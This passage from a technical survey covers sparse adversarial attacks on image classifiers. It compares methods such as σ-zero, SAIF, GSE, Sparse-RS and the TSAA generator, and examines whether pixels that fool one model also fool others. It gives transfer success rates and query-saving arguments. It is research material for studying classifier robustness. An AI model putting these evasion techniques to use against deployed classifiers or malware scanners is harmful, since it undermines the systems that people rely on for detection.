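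σ-zero minimises the sum of a loss L and a count term ℓ̂₀(δ)/d, where d is the number of channel values. L is zero once the model errs and equals the margin plus 1 until then, so it always exceeds the count term, which is at most 1. In practice, the attack lowers the margin until the label changes, reduces the count until the correct label returns, and repeats. Attacks that weight the two terms with an adjustable constant often have to search for a suitable value for each image, which σ-zero avoids.

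The smooth count leaves many changes very close to zero but not exactly zero, so after every step σ-zero sets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly whenever the current image fools the model, and falls slightly whenever it does not. The attack returns the successful perturbation that changes the fewest values. When Cinà and colleagues removed the thresholding step, the attack changed nearly all of the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The complete attack changed a median of 32 on one model and 20 on another.

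Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, also smooth the count, but they start with a standard ℓ∞ attack that changes almost every value by up to 4/255. Their method then learns a weight for each element and penalises the number of positive weights. That number is a sum of step functions, each jumping from 0 to 1, so they replace the derivative of the step with a narrow bell curve. Elements whose weights fall low enough return to their original values, and the others can change by more than 4/255. They chose the dense starting point partly to avoid poor local solutions. It probably also affects which elements end up in the final set, because the dense attack determines whether each element first gets brighter or darker.

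### Limiting count and size together

The attacks described so far let each element take any valid value. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) limits both the number of changed channel values and the size of each change. It uses a mask s with entries between 0 and 1 and a perturbation p, and maximises the model's error on x + s ⊙ p. The entries of s add up to at most k, and no entry of p may exceed ε.

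SAIF relies on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the permitted region and so needs no projection. At each step it uses the gradient to find the extreme point of the region that looks best. For the mask, this is a vector z with 1 at the k most promising positions and 0 elsewhere. For the perturbation, it is a vector with +ε or −ε in every position. The algorithm then moves part of the way:

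s ← s + η(z − s),

and likewise for p. The step size η shrinks over time. A position that looks promising in only a few iterations ends up with a low mask value, so a single misleading gradient matters less. However, s is an average of many masks, so it can have more than k non-zero entries even though they add up to k or less. The limit on s is therefore only a convenient approximation to a limit on the count.

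In the experiments, the number of elements the attack needed depended strongly on how much each could change. SAIF fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 299 × 299 inputs, on every image by changing 100 channel values when each could change freely. When each value could change by at most 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the smallest tested number that fooled the model on every image was 200. With a limit of 10, it was 3,000, or about 1.1% of all channel values. The limit on size thus increased the number of critical elements thirtyfold for the same model and attack.

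When allowed to change 100 channel values by any amount, SparseFool fooled Inception-v3 on 32.1% of images and GreedyFool on 35.3%. Part of this gap may arise because the developers of both attacks counted pixels, while Imtiaz and colleagues counted channel values. Zhong and Liu, however, report that SAIF gets stuck in local minima and does poorly against models trained on adversarial examples.

### Choosing groups of pixels

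Isolated pixels with extreme colours are easy to see and, when scattered, hard to relate to anything in the picture. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) looks for a few compact groups of pixels instead.

The attack has two phases. The first chooses positions by adding a penalty λ Σ|δ_i|^½ to the loss. The square root penalizes scattered changes more than concentrated ones. For example, a single change of 0.04 adds 0.2 to the sum, while four changes of 0.01, which have the same total, add 0.4. After each gradient step, the method sets every change below a threshold to zero. It then lowers λ for pixels near those it has already changed and raises λ elsewhere, so existing groups tend to grow. The second phase keeps the chosen positions fixed and searches for an adversarial example that changes them as little as possible in ℓ2 norm.

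On CIFAR-10, GSE succeeded on every image and changed an average of 41.7 pixels in 1.7 groups. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, it changed 1,629 pixels, about 3% of the image, in 8.4 groups. StrAttack, an older method for grouped changes, needed 7,265 pixels. These figures count whole pixels and the changes are small, so they are not directly comparable with figures for attacks that count channel values. Still, GSE changed far more pixels on ImageNet than the few dozen that ungrouped attacks often need. It finds regions where small changes work, but does not search for the smallest set of pixels.

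The counts also depend heavily on the target label. Sadiku and colleagues tried ten wrong labels for each ImageNet image. On ResNet-50, the easiest label took an average of 3,516 pixels and the hardest 21,675.

### Random search against gradients

An attacker who can see a model's gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot, since gradients can always be ignored. For several years, published sparse attacks did not reflect this advantage. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2022) described a black-box attack, first released in 2020, that outperformed the white-box attacks of its day.

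Sparse-RS starts with k random pixels and sets each to a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for new random ones, also with random extreme colours, and runs the model. It keeps the swap only if the margin falls. The number of swapped pixels shrinks over time, but every trial uses the full budget of k pixels.

Croce and colleagues tested the attacks on two ImageNet models with a budget of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. The table gives robust accuracy.

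| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, single-pixel version | white-box | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| PGD₀ | white-box | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| Sparse-RS, 10,000 queries | black-box | 1.8% | 4.2% |

With 50 channel values instead of 50 pixels, the gap was much smaller. Sparse-RS left the models with accuracies of 7.2% and 11.2%, compared with 10.4% and 12.8% for the best white-box attack.

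Croce and colleagues attribute the weakness of projected gradient attacks to the discrete structure of the problem. Gradient methods need a continuous set to move within, while random search needs only a way to generate permitted candidates. Gradient quality was not the main obstacle, at least for the saliency-map attack. In that attack, exact gradients did slightly worse than rough estimates from queries, which left accuracies of 50.4% and 55.2%.

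The speed of Sparse-RS also suggests that successful sets of pixels are common. When it could change 150 pixels, about 0.3% of the image, it fooled the VGG network on every image and needed no more than 25 queries for half of them. A search that starts from random positions could hardly find the only working set in 25 queries, so many different sets of that size must be able to change the decision. Belonging to one of them is therefore weak evidence that a pixel is critical.

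White-box attacks have since caught up with Sparse-RS. Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS on ImageNet, allowing each attack to change up to 100 channel values. On an ordinary ResNet-18, the success rates were 99.7% for σ-zero, 95.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD and 89.3% for Sparse-RS. On a vision transformer trained to resist attacks, they were 78.8%, 66.3% and 45.9%. The gradient attacks ran for 1,000 iterations, each with one forward and one backward pass, so Sparse-RS received 2,000 forward passes to match their computation. This was only a fifth of the queries that Croce and colleagues had used. In additional tests by Cinà and colleagues with up to 10,000 queries, σ-zero remained competitive.

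Random search still wins in some cases. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Sparse-RS beat Sparse-PGD by 72.5% to 66.4% with 24 channel values, but Sparse-PGD won by 99.8% to 94.3% with 100. On one of the two handwritten-digit models, Sparse-RS beat σ-zero by 98.9% to 98.1% with 24 values. Cinà and colleagues overlook this result when they write that σ-zero's only loss was to Sparse-PGD, on one CIFAR-10 model. Zhong and Liu recommend testing a model with both Sparse-PGD and a black-box sparse attack, because the combination estimates robustness more reliably than Sparse-PGD alone.

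### How far the methods disagree

Running several attacks on the same model and images gives the cleanest comparison. Cinà and colleagues did this on ImageNet and recorded the median number of channel values each attack changed.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Robust vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 5 | 23 |
| Brendel–Bethge, started from an adversarial image | 7 | 31 |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 12 | 58 |
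| Elastic-Net | 460 | 572 |

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts far from the original image and follows the decision boundary back towards it. Its results came close to σ-zero's, but it took 232 seconds per image on the ResNet-18, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. Fast Minimum-Norm is a general gradient attack with no special treatment of the ℓ0 count. Elastic-Net minimises the ℓ1 norm, and its result shows that a small total change can still be spread over many elements.

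The absolute medians are less informative because they appear to include images that the model already misclassifies, to which Cinà and colleagues assign a count of zero. Including these images lowers every median, most of all for models with many errors. This may help explain why one robust model had a median of 3, below the ordinary ResNet-18's median of 5.

Lin and colleagues got very different numbers when they measured how many "pixels" each attack had to change on average to fool VGG-16 on every ImageNet image. Their own method needed 57, SparseFool 234 and the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack 424. However, they also describe 57 as 0.04% of the image, which fits a count of the 150,528 channel values in a 224 × 224 photograph. As a share of its 50,176 pixels, 57 would be 0.11%. Each pixel has three channel values, so the 57 changes affect between 19 and 57 actual pixels.

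In the same comparison, Fast Minimum-Norm needed 632 channel values and Sparse-RS needed 758, both more than SparseFool. Croce and colleagues found the reverse order when they gave each attack 50 channel values on a closely related VGG-16 network.

| Attack | Average count for complete success, Lin and colleagues | Accuracy left after 50 changes, Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 234 | 56.4% |
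| Fast Minimum-Norm | 632 | 16.2% |
| Sparse-RS | 758 | 7.2% |

Some of this conflict may come from what each study measured. An average over all images depends heavily on the few hardest to attack, while a fixed budget of 50 shows how many images are easy to attack. Sparse-RS also uses its whole budget every time, so if Lin and colleagues gave it one budget for all images, the hardest image would have determined the result. Differences in settings and code may also matter. Still, VGG-16 seems unlikely to require hundreds of changed values on a typical image, since Sparse-RS fooled a closely related model with 50 on more than nine images in ten. The ranking by Lin and colleagues, which does not include σ-zero, is best read as applying only to their setup.

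Each of these counts is an upper limit on the true minimum. On the robust vision transformer, results from Fast Minimum-Norm alone would have suggested that a typical decision depended on 58 values, but σ-zero later found successful sets with a median of 23. Another attack may reduce that number again. Cinà and colleagues mention a benchmark in which σ-zero came very close to the best result from any tested attack on each image, but those best results are also only upper limits.

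The positions also depend on the solver. SparseFool favours a small total change, GSE favours neighbouring pixels, and the method of Lin and colleagues takes its starting directions from a dense attack. Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD start at random, so two runs of the same attack on the same image can return different sets. To show that a set is a contrastive explanation, an analyst would have to rule out every smaller set inside it, with every permitted choice of values. The pruning stages described above test far fewer possibilities, because they restore only one or a few elements at a time and try only some values for the rest.

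## From one model's critical elements to an attack on another

The case for using a surrogate's critical elements against a target has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A white-box sparse attack finds elements that are critical to the surrogate.
2. Models trained for the same task share critical elements.
3. An attacker who knows these elements succeeds against the target more often, or with fewer queries, than one who doesn't.
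4. Access to one model's internals therefore endangers other models.

Premise 1 holds in a limited sense, because some of the positions an attack changes may be unnecessary. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) goes further and claims that its attack on groups of neighbouring pixels highlights the regions critical to the network. But those regions are compact partly because the method is designed to favour groups.

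Premise 2 has to mean that a set of elements that can flip the surrogate's decision can usually flip the target's too. It can't require an attack to return the same list for both models, because many attacks can tie for smallest on a single decision. Premise 3 compares attackers with and without a surrogate, and the attacker without one is a serious competitor. Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, uses only the target's scores.

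### Positions, values or both

*Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) splits a perturbation into positions and values, as Sparse-PGD does. In the strong form of the argument, both carry over to the target, so the attacker reuses both. In the weak form, only the positions carry over, so the attacker keeps them and looks for new values.

The strong form is more dangerous because the attacker can send the finished example without any feedback from the target. A malware author who never sees the scanner's output needs the strong form. The weak form normally requires queries, possibly many. An attacker who knows five correct pixel positions and tries only the eight extreme colours still has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. Seeing the target's scores makes this search much easier, since the attacker can improve one pixel at a time.

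If a finished example fools the target, changing its positions can flip the target's decision, so the positions have transferred too. But positions can transfer even when the example does not. Suppose the surrogate errs when a certain pixel gets brighter and the target errs when the same pixel gets darker. An example that brightens the pixel then makes the target more confident in the correct label, although darkening that pixel would fool it.

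### Two targets for the four-feature classifier

The four-feature classifier can serve as a surrogate. Its weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1, all features start at 1, and an attack must switch off features with a combined weight of at least 4. Two targets have the same threshold. Target A has weights 3, 2, 1 and 2, and target B has weights 1, 3, 2 and 2. The table shows the combined weight of each pair, with successful attacks in bold.

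| Pair switched off | Surrogate | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | **5** | **5** | **4** |
| {1,3} | **5** | **4** | 3 |
| {1,4} | **4** | **5** | 3 |
| {2,3} | **4** | 3 | **5** |
| {2,4} | 3 | **4** | **5** |
| {3,4} | 3 | 3 | **4** |

Four of the six pairs fool each target, so a random pair succeeds 67% of the time. Of the surrogate's four pairs, three (75%) succeed against target A but only two (50%) succeed against target B, so using the surrogate against target B is worse than choosing a pair at random.

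The same holds for the number of queries. An attacker who tries all six pairs in random order needs 1.4 queries on average to find one that works. Trying only the surrogate's pairs takes an average of 1.25 queries against target A and 1.67 against target B.

In this example, features can only be switched off, so the strong and weak forms are the same. The example also shows that premise 2 can be partly true while premise 3 is false. Target B shares two successful pairs with the surrogate, but an attacker would have done better without the list.

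### Similar decision boundaries

One explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested this on handwritten digits and Android malware in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They moved in a straight line from a test input towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest input of another class, and towards a random input, and compared the distances at which each model changed its label.

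For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. In the direction of the nearest digit of another class, for example, a logistic regression model's boundary was about 4 units from the input in ℓ2 distance, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of that boundary. A perturbation somewhat longer than needed to fool the surrogate should therefore fool the target too.

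Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of each image fooled the networks. For two fully connected digit networks, an average of 44 fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, which are closer to modern image classifiers, the averages were 15 and 2. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites the figure of 25 as a sign that the space of transferable examples is large, but the convolutional result is much weaker evidence of this.

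*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that an example transfers exactly when one of the target's decision boundaries separates the original input from the altered one. Overall similarity between the two models makes this more likely, but the result depends on the individual input and the direction of the attack. The paper also cites earlier work in which success rates changed when the surrogate and the target swapped roles, which a symmetric measure of similarity can't explain.

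Sparse attacks use only directions that change a few pixels, and the digit measurements didn't separate these from other directions. Adversarial examples also may not transfer between two models even if both are accurate and vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit data on which transfer failed between a linear and a quadratic model.

### Predictive but brittle features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the transfer of attacks between models to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs every input to lower y·f(x). The other useful features are non-robust,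 or brittle. Models trained on similar data probably learn similar brittle features, so a perturbation that exploits them in one model should work on another.

To test whether such features carry real information, the researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a model gave it a chosen wrong label, then trained a new model on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. But on ordinary test images, where guessing would be 10% accurate, the new model was 63.3% accurate when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% accurate when all images of a class received the same wrong label.

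The researchers also trained five network architectures on data of the second kind, made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this data. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if the models share features.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that adversarial examples can also exploit quirks of a single trained model. Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fooled one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still favoured the correct label. These perturbations produced the chosen wrong label in 98.6% of attempts on the original network but in only 0.8% on a newly trained one. An ordinary attack succeeded on the newly trained network in 52.1% of attempts. All these networks had the same architecture and task.

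Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features. They added that a model trained on Nakkiran's examples learned almost nothing about ordinary images, which supports the link between transfer and shared features. Premise 2 therefore depends on the attack, since different methods can find weaknesses that a model shares with others or weaknesses unique to it.

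Whether models share features may also depend on how they were trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that brittle features taken from supervised models are largely useless to models trained by self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes brittle features that are entangled with robust ones from those that are artefacts of a data set. The grey edge pixels that revealed which digits were computer-generated were such an artefact, so a second model would probably rely on them only if its training data contained them too.

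Even models that use the same feature may have different critical pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so one model could compute the feature mainly from one pixel and another model from the pixel beside it. The two would agree on nearly all ordinary photographs. A dense attack that brightens the whole area would affect both models, while a sparse attack on one pixel might affect only one of them.

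Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Transfer Attack* that attacks computed directly on pixels exploit fine-grained patterns specific to an architecture, and so transfer poorly from convolutional networks to vision transformers. Their dense attack favours smooth changes. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, it beat the best earlier method by an average of 13.7 percentage points on four transformer-type targets. Sparse attacks can't use such changes, because altering an isolated pixel is about the least smooth change possible.

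### Gradient alignment and simple surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a measure of transfer from gradients. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss, which measures its error, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If the loss is roughly linear near the input, a perturbation δ raises the target's loss by δ·g. With an ℓ2 limit of ε, the best attack on the surrogate follows ĝ, and the target's loss rises by

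ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack on the target would raise it by ε‖g‖₂, so cos θ is the share of the effect that survives the transfer.

The researchers also considered how much a surrogate's loss would change if it were trained on a different sample of data. The loss varies less for simple models, which are kept from fitting every detail during training. In tests on the digits 8 and 9, the simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) cites similar findings by Wu and colleagues, who linked better transfer to similar architecture, lower capacity and high accuracy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that dense attacks also transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates than from ordinary ones.

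Alignment works differently for a sparse attack. Under an ℓ1 limit, and ignoring the valid range, the best perturbation puts the whole change into the element k with the largest |ĝ_k|. The target's loss then rises by

ε · sign(ĝ_k) · g_k,

compared with ε · max|g_i| for a white-box attack. The result depends on one entry of the target's gradient. If g_k is large but has the opposite sign, the values fail to transfer while the position remains useful, which is the weak form of the argument.

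In the four-feature example, cos θ between the surrogate and target A is 17/18, or 0.94. For target B it is 15/18, or 0.83, which also looks high. A dense perturbation along the surrogate's gradient would fool target B if it were about 20% longer than the one needed to fool the surrogate. But feature 1, the surrogate's steepest, has only a third of the effect on target B that target B's steepest feature has. Two models can therefore be similar enough for a dense attack to transfer and still differ in which element matters most.

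Demontis and colleagues also tested sparse changes on Android apps described by 5,000 yes-or-no features, letting the attacker add up to 30 features to each malicious app. Simpler surrogates again transferred better. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, resisted these attacks much better than they had resisted dense attacks on digits. The researchers explain that a dense attack reaches every tree because it changes almost every feature, while a few changes are unlikely to affect every tree.

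A real attacker can't calculate the alignment because it requires the target's gradient. A single similarity score also doesn't cover every attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on models that detect fake images. Transfer depended more on a shared network backbone for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for the other.

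### Why the smallest attack may transfer badly

An attack that minimises the number of changed elements is designed to change only enough of them to make the surrogate misclassify the input, so the result barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues note that examples the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence transfer better than minimum-distance examples.

The measurements by Tramèr and colleagues show why the extra distance helps. In one test on digits, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 units away in the adversarial direction, and the boundary of an adversarially trained target was on average 0.63 units from the surrogate's. A perturbation of length 5 was more than long enough to cross both. A sparse attack often can't go further by changing the same pixels more, because they are already black or white. It has to change additional pixels, even though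 it aims to change as few as possible.

For example, the three four-feature models agree on the label of every input with zero, one, three or four features switched off. They disagree only on inputs with two features off, which is where the smallest attacks on the original input end up. Switching off any three features fools all three models.

Ranking elements on one model also favours elements that matter more to that model than to others. Suppose each pixel's slope is the sum of a part common to all models and a part specific to each model, and that the two parts are independent, equally variable and zero on average. If a pixel has a slope of 4 on the surrogate, the common part is expected to be 2, so the expected slope on the target is also 2. A minimal attack that lowers the surrogate's margin from 1 to just below 0 would then lower the target's by only about 0.5. Dense attacks lose the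 same share of their effect on average, but the loss varies less because it is averaged over thousands of pixels, and these attacks usually move the input further than is needed to fool the surrogate.

He and colleagues say earlier sparse attacks transfer poorly because they rely on one model's gradient for one image. They instead trained a generator network on the whole ImageNet training set to produce the perturbations. They report that in one transfer test their attack succeeded about four times as often as GreedyFool while changing fewer pixels.

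Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, fitted a single perturbation to 256 images. It changed 5% of the pixels, or about 2,500 in a 224 × 224 photograph. It fooled models on more than half of the images and, by their account, transferred well. But because it changes so many pixels, and the same ones in every image, their positions are poor evidence of what any one decision depends on. An attacker who wants better transfer may have to accept a list of pixels that explains less about the surrogate.

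Dense attacks can also overfit. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which a basic ten-step attack fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images but a VGG-16 on only 36.5%. A one-step version fooled the surrogate on only 49.2% of images but the VGG-16 on 54.6%.

### How much a list of positions can save

A location prior is a ranking or mask of positions, taken from a surrogate and used to decide where a black-box search looks first. It can reduce the number of candidates the search has to consider. For example, there are about 2.65 × 10²¹ ways to choose five pixels from an image of 50,176. If the prior confines the search to a tenth of the image, or 5,017 pixels, about 2.64 × 10¹⁶ sets remain, a reduction of about 100,000-fold.

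The attacker gets the full speed-up of about 100,000 times only if every successful set lies inside the mask. For an attacker who tries sets at random, the speed-up is about 100,000 multiplied by the fraction of successful sets inside the mask. If the mask were unrelated to the target, each of a set's five pixels would have a one-in-ten chance of lying inside it, so the mask would contain about one successful set in 100,000 and the attacker would gain nothing. If the mask contains no successful set, the search cannot succeed, however many queries the attacker makes.

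A moderately good mask could still help a great deal. Suppose the target's successful sets are all groups of five from some pool of useful pixels, and the mask covers half of that pool. The mask then contains only about 1/32 of the successful sets, but the random search still runs roughly 3,000 times faster.

The mask would help practical attacks less, because they don't try whole sets blindly. Searching only inside it would cut CornerSearch's first pass from 401,408 queries to about 40,000, a tenfold reduction. The reduction may be even smaller for attacks that can change more pixels. Sparse-RS fooled a VGG network within 25 queries by changing 150 pixels, so no prior could have cut its queries by more than a factor of 25.

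The prior can therefore save the most queries when the budget is very small and successful sets are rare, but a surrogate's list is also more likely to miss those sets then. The attacker can limit the wasted queries by using the prior as a starting point. If the first 1,000 queries stay inside the mask and later ones cover the whole image, a misleading prior adds at most 1,000 queries.

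## Whether sparse perturbations fool other models

In the strong form of the transfer argument, a finished sparse perturbation must fool the target model without any queries to it. Researchers have tested this mostly on ImageNet classifiers and found transfer success rates from under 1% to 99%. The rates depend on the attack, the source and target models, and how far each pixel may change.

### Per-image attacks and a trained generator

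In 2021, He and colleagues measured how well sparse attacks transfer between ImageNet models. They attacked 5,000 images on a surrogate, Inception-v3, and tested the altered images on three other networks. Each changed pixel could take any valid colour.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool, standard | 0.11% | 100% | 2.16% | 5.38% | 1.38% |
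| GreedyFool, stronger | 0.67% | 100% | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| SparseFool, stronger | 0.52% | 100% | 11.76% | 24.50% | 6.96% |
| PGD₀ | 0.56% | 56.50% | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
| TSAA | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |
| TSAA, one image at a time | 0.47% | 87.07% | 43.97% | 65.52% | 23.28% |

The standard version of GreedyFool stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the image. It changed about 100 pixels per image and fooled the surrogate every time, but it fooled ResNet-50 on only about 2% of images. The stronger version keeps adding pixels until the surrogate scores a wrong class above the correct one by a set margin. It changed about 600 pixels per image and raised the rate on ResNet-50 sevenfold, which would be expected if the smallest attacks barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary.

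TSAA is He and colleagues' own attack. It trains a generator, a neural network that takes an image and returns a perturbation for it. An encoder first compresses the image. One decoder turns the result into an array r of proposed changes, and a second decoder gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1. Rounding the scores produces a mask m of zeros and ones, and the perturbation is δ = r ⊙ m. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

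L_adv + λ_s ‖m‖₁ + λ_q ‖ϱ − m‖₂.

L_adv is the surrogate's margin, or zero once the surrogate misclassifies the image. The second term counts the pixels in the mask, and λ_s sets how much each one adds to the loss. The third term is a penalty that keeps the unrounded scores, ϱ, close to 0 or 1.

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block training. TSAA therefore rounds a random half of the scores at each training step and passes gradients only through the others. When He and colleagues trained the generator without rounding, its success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 63.76% to 29.06%. When they removed the mask and penalised the size of the changes directly, the generator altered 83% of the pixels.

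Training the generator takes a lot of computation but is done only once. After that, the generator takes six milliseconds per image and needs no gradients, whereas the stronger version of GreedyFool took 63 seconds.

He and colleagues claim that attacks fitted to a single image overfit the surrogate. To test this, they trained a separate generator for each test image. These generators fooled the surrogate more often than the ordinary TSAA did but fooled every target model less often (last row of the table), which supports the claim.

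Overfitting to single images can't be the whole explanation, though. The single-image generators fooled ResNet-50 twice as often as PGD₀ and almost three times as often as GreedyFool, while changing fewer pixels. More than half of TSAA's lead over GreedyFool on ResNet-50 therefore came from something other than the extra images, perhaps the regular patterns that convolutional generators tend to produce.

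TSAA's advantage also depended on the direction of transfer. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, it succeeded on 25.90% of images by changing 0.59% of the pixels, while GreedyFool reached 29.12% by changing 0.75%. He and colleagues suspect image size is responsible, because Inception-v3 takes 299 × 299 inputs and ResNet-50 takes 224 × 224.

The high transfer rates on VGG-16 are weak evidence that it shares critical elements with the surrogate, because VGG-16 may simply be easy to fool with several hundred extreme pixels. TSAA fooled VGG-16 on 86% of images but its own surrogate on only 61%, and the random search Sparse-RS often fooled a VGG network within 25 queries. Changing the same number of random pixels by equally large amounts would be a useful control, but the comparison does not include it.

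Targeted attacks rarely transferred. He et al. tested two wrong labels as targets, "vulture" and "bubble". GreedyFool produced the chosen label in at least 99.9% of attempts on the surrogate, but in at most 0.16% on any other model. TSAA produced "vulture" in 34.28% of attempts on the surrogate and at most 0.40% on the other models. It produced "bubble" in 35.38% of attempts on the surrogate and between 3.66% and 10.38% on the other models.

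Even the "bubble" result may depend little on the surrogate. PGD₀ never produced that label on the surrogate, but VGG-16 assigned it to 6.50% of the PGD₀ images. Some models apparently assign "bubble" to a fair number of images with scattered extreme pixels, regardless of how the attacker chose the pixels.

### More pixels, more transfer

He and colleagues also tested faint changes, in which each channel value could change by at most 10 on a 0 to 255 scale. The generator then needed to change far more pixels. They varied λ_s to measure how its success depended on density, and compared it with two dense generator attacks under the same limit. Inception-v3 was again the surrogate.

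| Attack | Pixels changed | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAA | 7.98% | 32.82% | 36.00% | 20.60% |
| TSAA | 14.47% | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% |
| TSAA | 27.54% | 70.90% | 75.82% | 54.34% |
| TSAA | 39.26% | 86.84% | 90.54% | 76.82% |
| GAP (dense) | 98.98% | 82.42% | 86.26% | 72.14% |
| Cross-domain perturbations (dense) | 99.91% | 88.96% | 95.86% | 83.76% |

At the highest density, where it changed 39% of the pixels, TSAA beat one dense attack and came fairly close to the other. He and colleagues conclude that dense attacks change many pixels unnecessarily. But 39% of an Inception-v3 input is about 35,000 pixels, far too many for a short list of critical elements. When TSAA changed 8%, or about 7,100 pixels, it succeeded less than half as often as either dense attack.

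### Transfer rates in 2026

Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, used the same magnitude limit and aimed for a density of 10%, about 5,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and five convolutional networks and five vision transformers as targets. For each target, they counted only the images it classified correctly before the attack.

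Song and Jung compared per-image attacks, which run a new search for every image, with three trained generators: TSAA, GPG (2026) and EGS-TSSA (2024). GPG trains the generator to produce values resembling those of a dense gradient attack. EGS-TSSA confines TSAA's changes to regions with features that are important to the surrogate. They trained each generator both in the usual way and with their own method of controlling density, labeled "feedback" in the table.

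| Attack | Pixels changed | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Mean of five convolutional targets | Mean of five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 10.00% | 100% | 18.78% | 6.85% |
| Sparse-PGD, exact gradient | 9.99% | 99.95% | 14.46% | 5.65% |
| Sparse-PGD, approximate gradient | 9.99% | 99.95% | 20.27% | 6.93% |
| SparseFool | 12.90% | 100% | 13.67% | 4.58% |
| GreedyFool | 12.72% | 100% | 15.60% | 5.91% |
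| TSAA | 10.86% | 75.41% | 25.23% | 7.48% |
| TSAA with feedback | 9.99% | 84.63% | 40.83% | 12.65% |
| GPG | 11.69% | 80.67% | 32.99% | 9.08% |
| GPG with feedback | 10.82% | 83.12% | 42.09% | 13.45% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 76.81% | 29.24% | 8.87% |
| EGS-TSSA with feedback | 10.89% | 87.54% | 29.54% | 8.47% |

The per-image attacks almost never failed on the surrogate, but the best of them fooled the convolutional targets on only a fifth of images and the transformers on 7%. Sparse-PGD transferred better with the approximate gradient, which Zhong and Liu found better for exploring new sets of pixels. The version without it succeeded just as often on the surrogate, so success there did not predict which version would transfer better.

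GPG with feedback had the best averages, but its results varied widely between targets. It fooled Wide ResNet-50, a wider relative of the surrogate, on 73.75% of images but Inception-v3 on only 13.52%. Without Wide ResNet-50, the average for the convolutional targets falls from 42% to 34%. Among the transformers, its success rate ranged from 7.49% on Swin-Tiny to 23.58% on TNT-Small. Feedback made GPG less effective on four of the ten targets, including Inception-v3 and VGG-16.

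The two studies agree well on PGD₀. He and colleagues also transferred attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 under the same magnitude limit and at almost the same density, and the two studies' PGD₀ rates differ by less than three percentage points on each target. The evidence that this per-image attack transfers weakly is therefore fairly solid for faint changes.

The TSAA results agree less well. On DenseNet-161, He and colleagues reported 51.18%, but the version Song and Jung trained without feedback reached only 28.71%. Averaged over the three shared targets, TSAA with feedback scored 9.3 percentage points higher than that retrained version but only 3.3 points higher than the original result. The comparison is rough because the training procedures and test images differ, but a weak baseline may explain a good part of TSAA's apparent gain from feedback.

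### Controlling the density

All three generators minimise an adversarial loss plus a sparsity penalty, L_adv + λL_spa. A larger λ leads to fewer changed pixels, but no formula gives the density for a particular λ, and the relationship shifts as the generator learns. Developers have usually trained with one value, checked the density and adjusted λ by hand.

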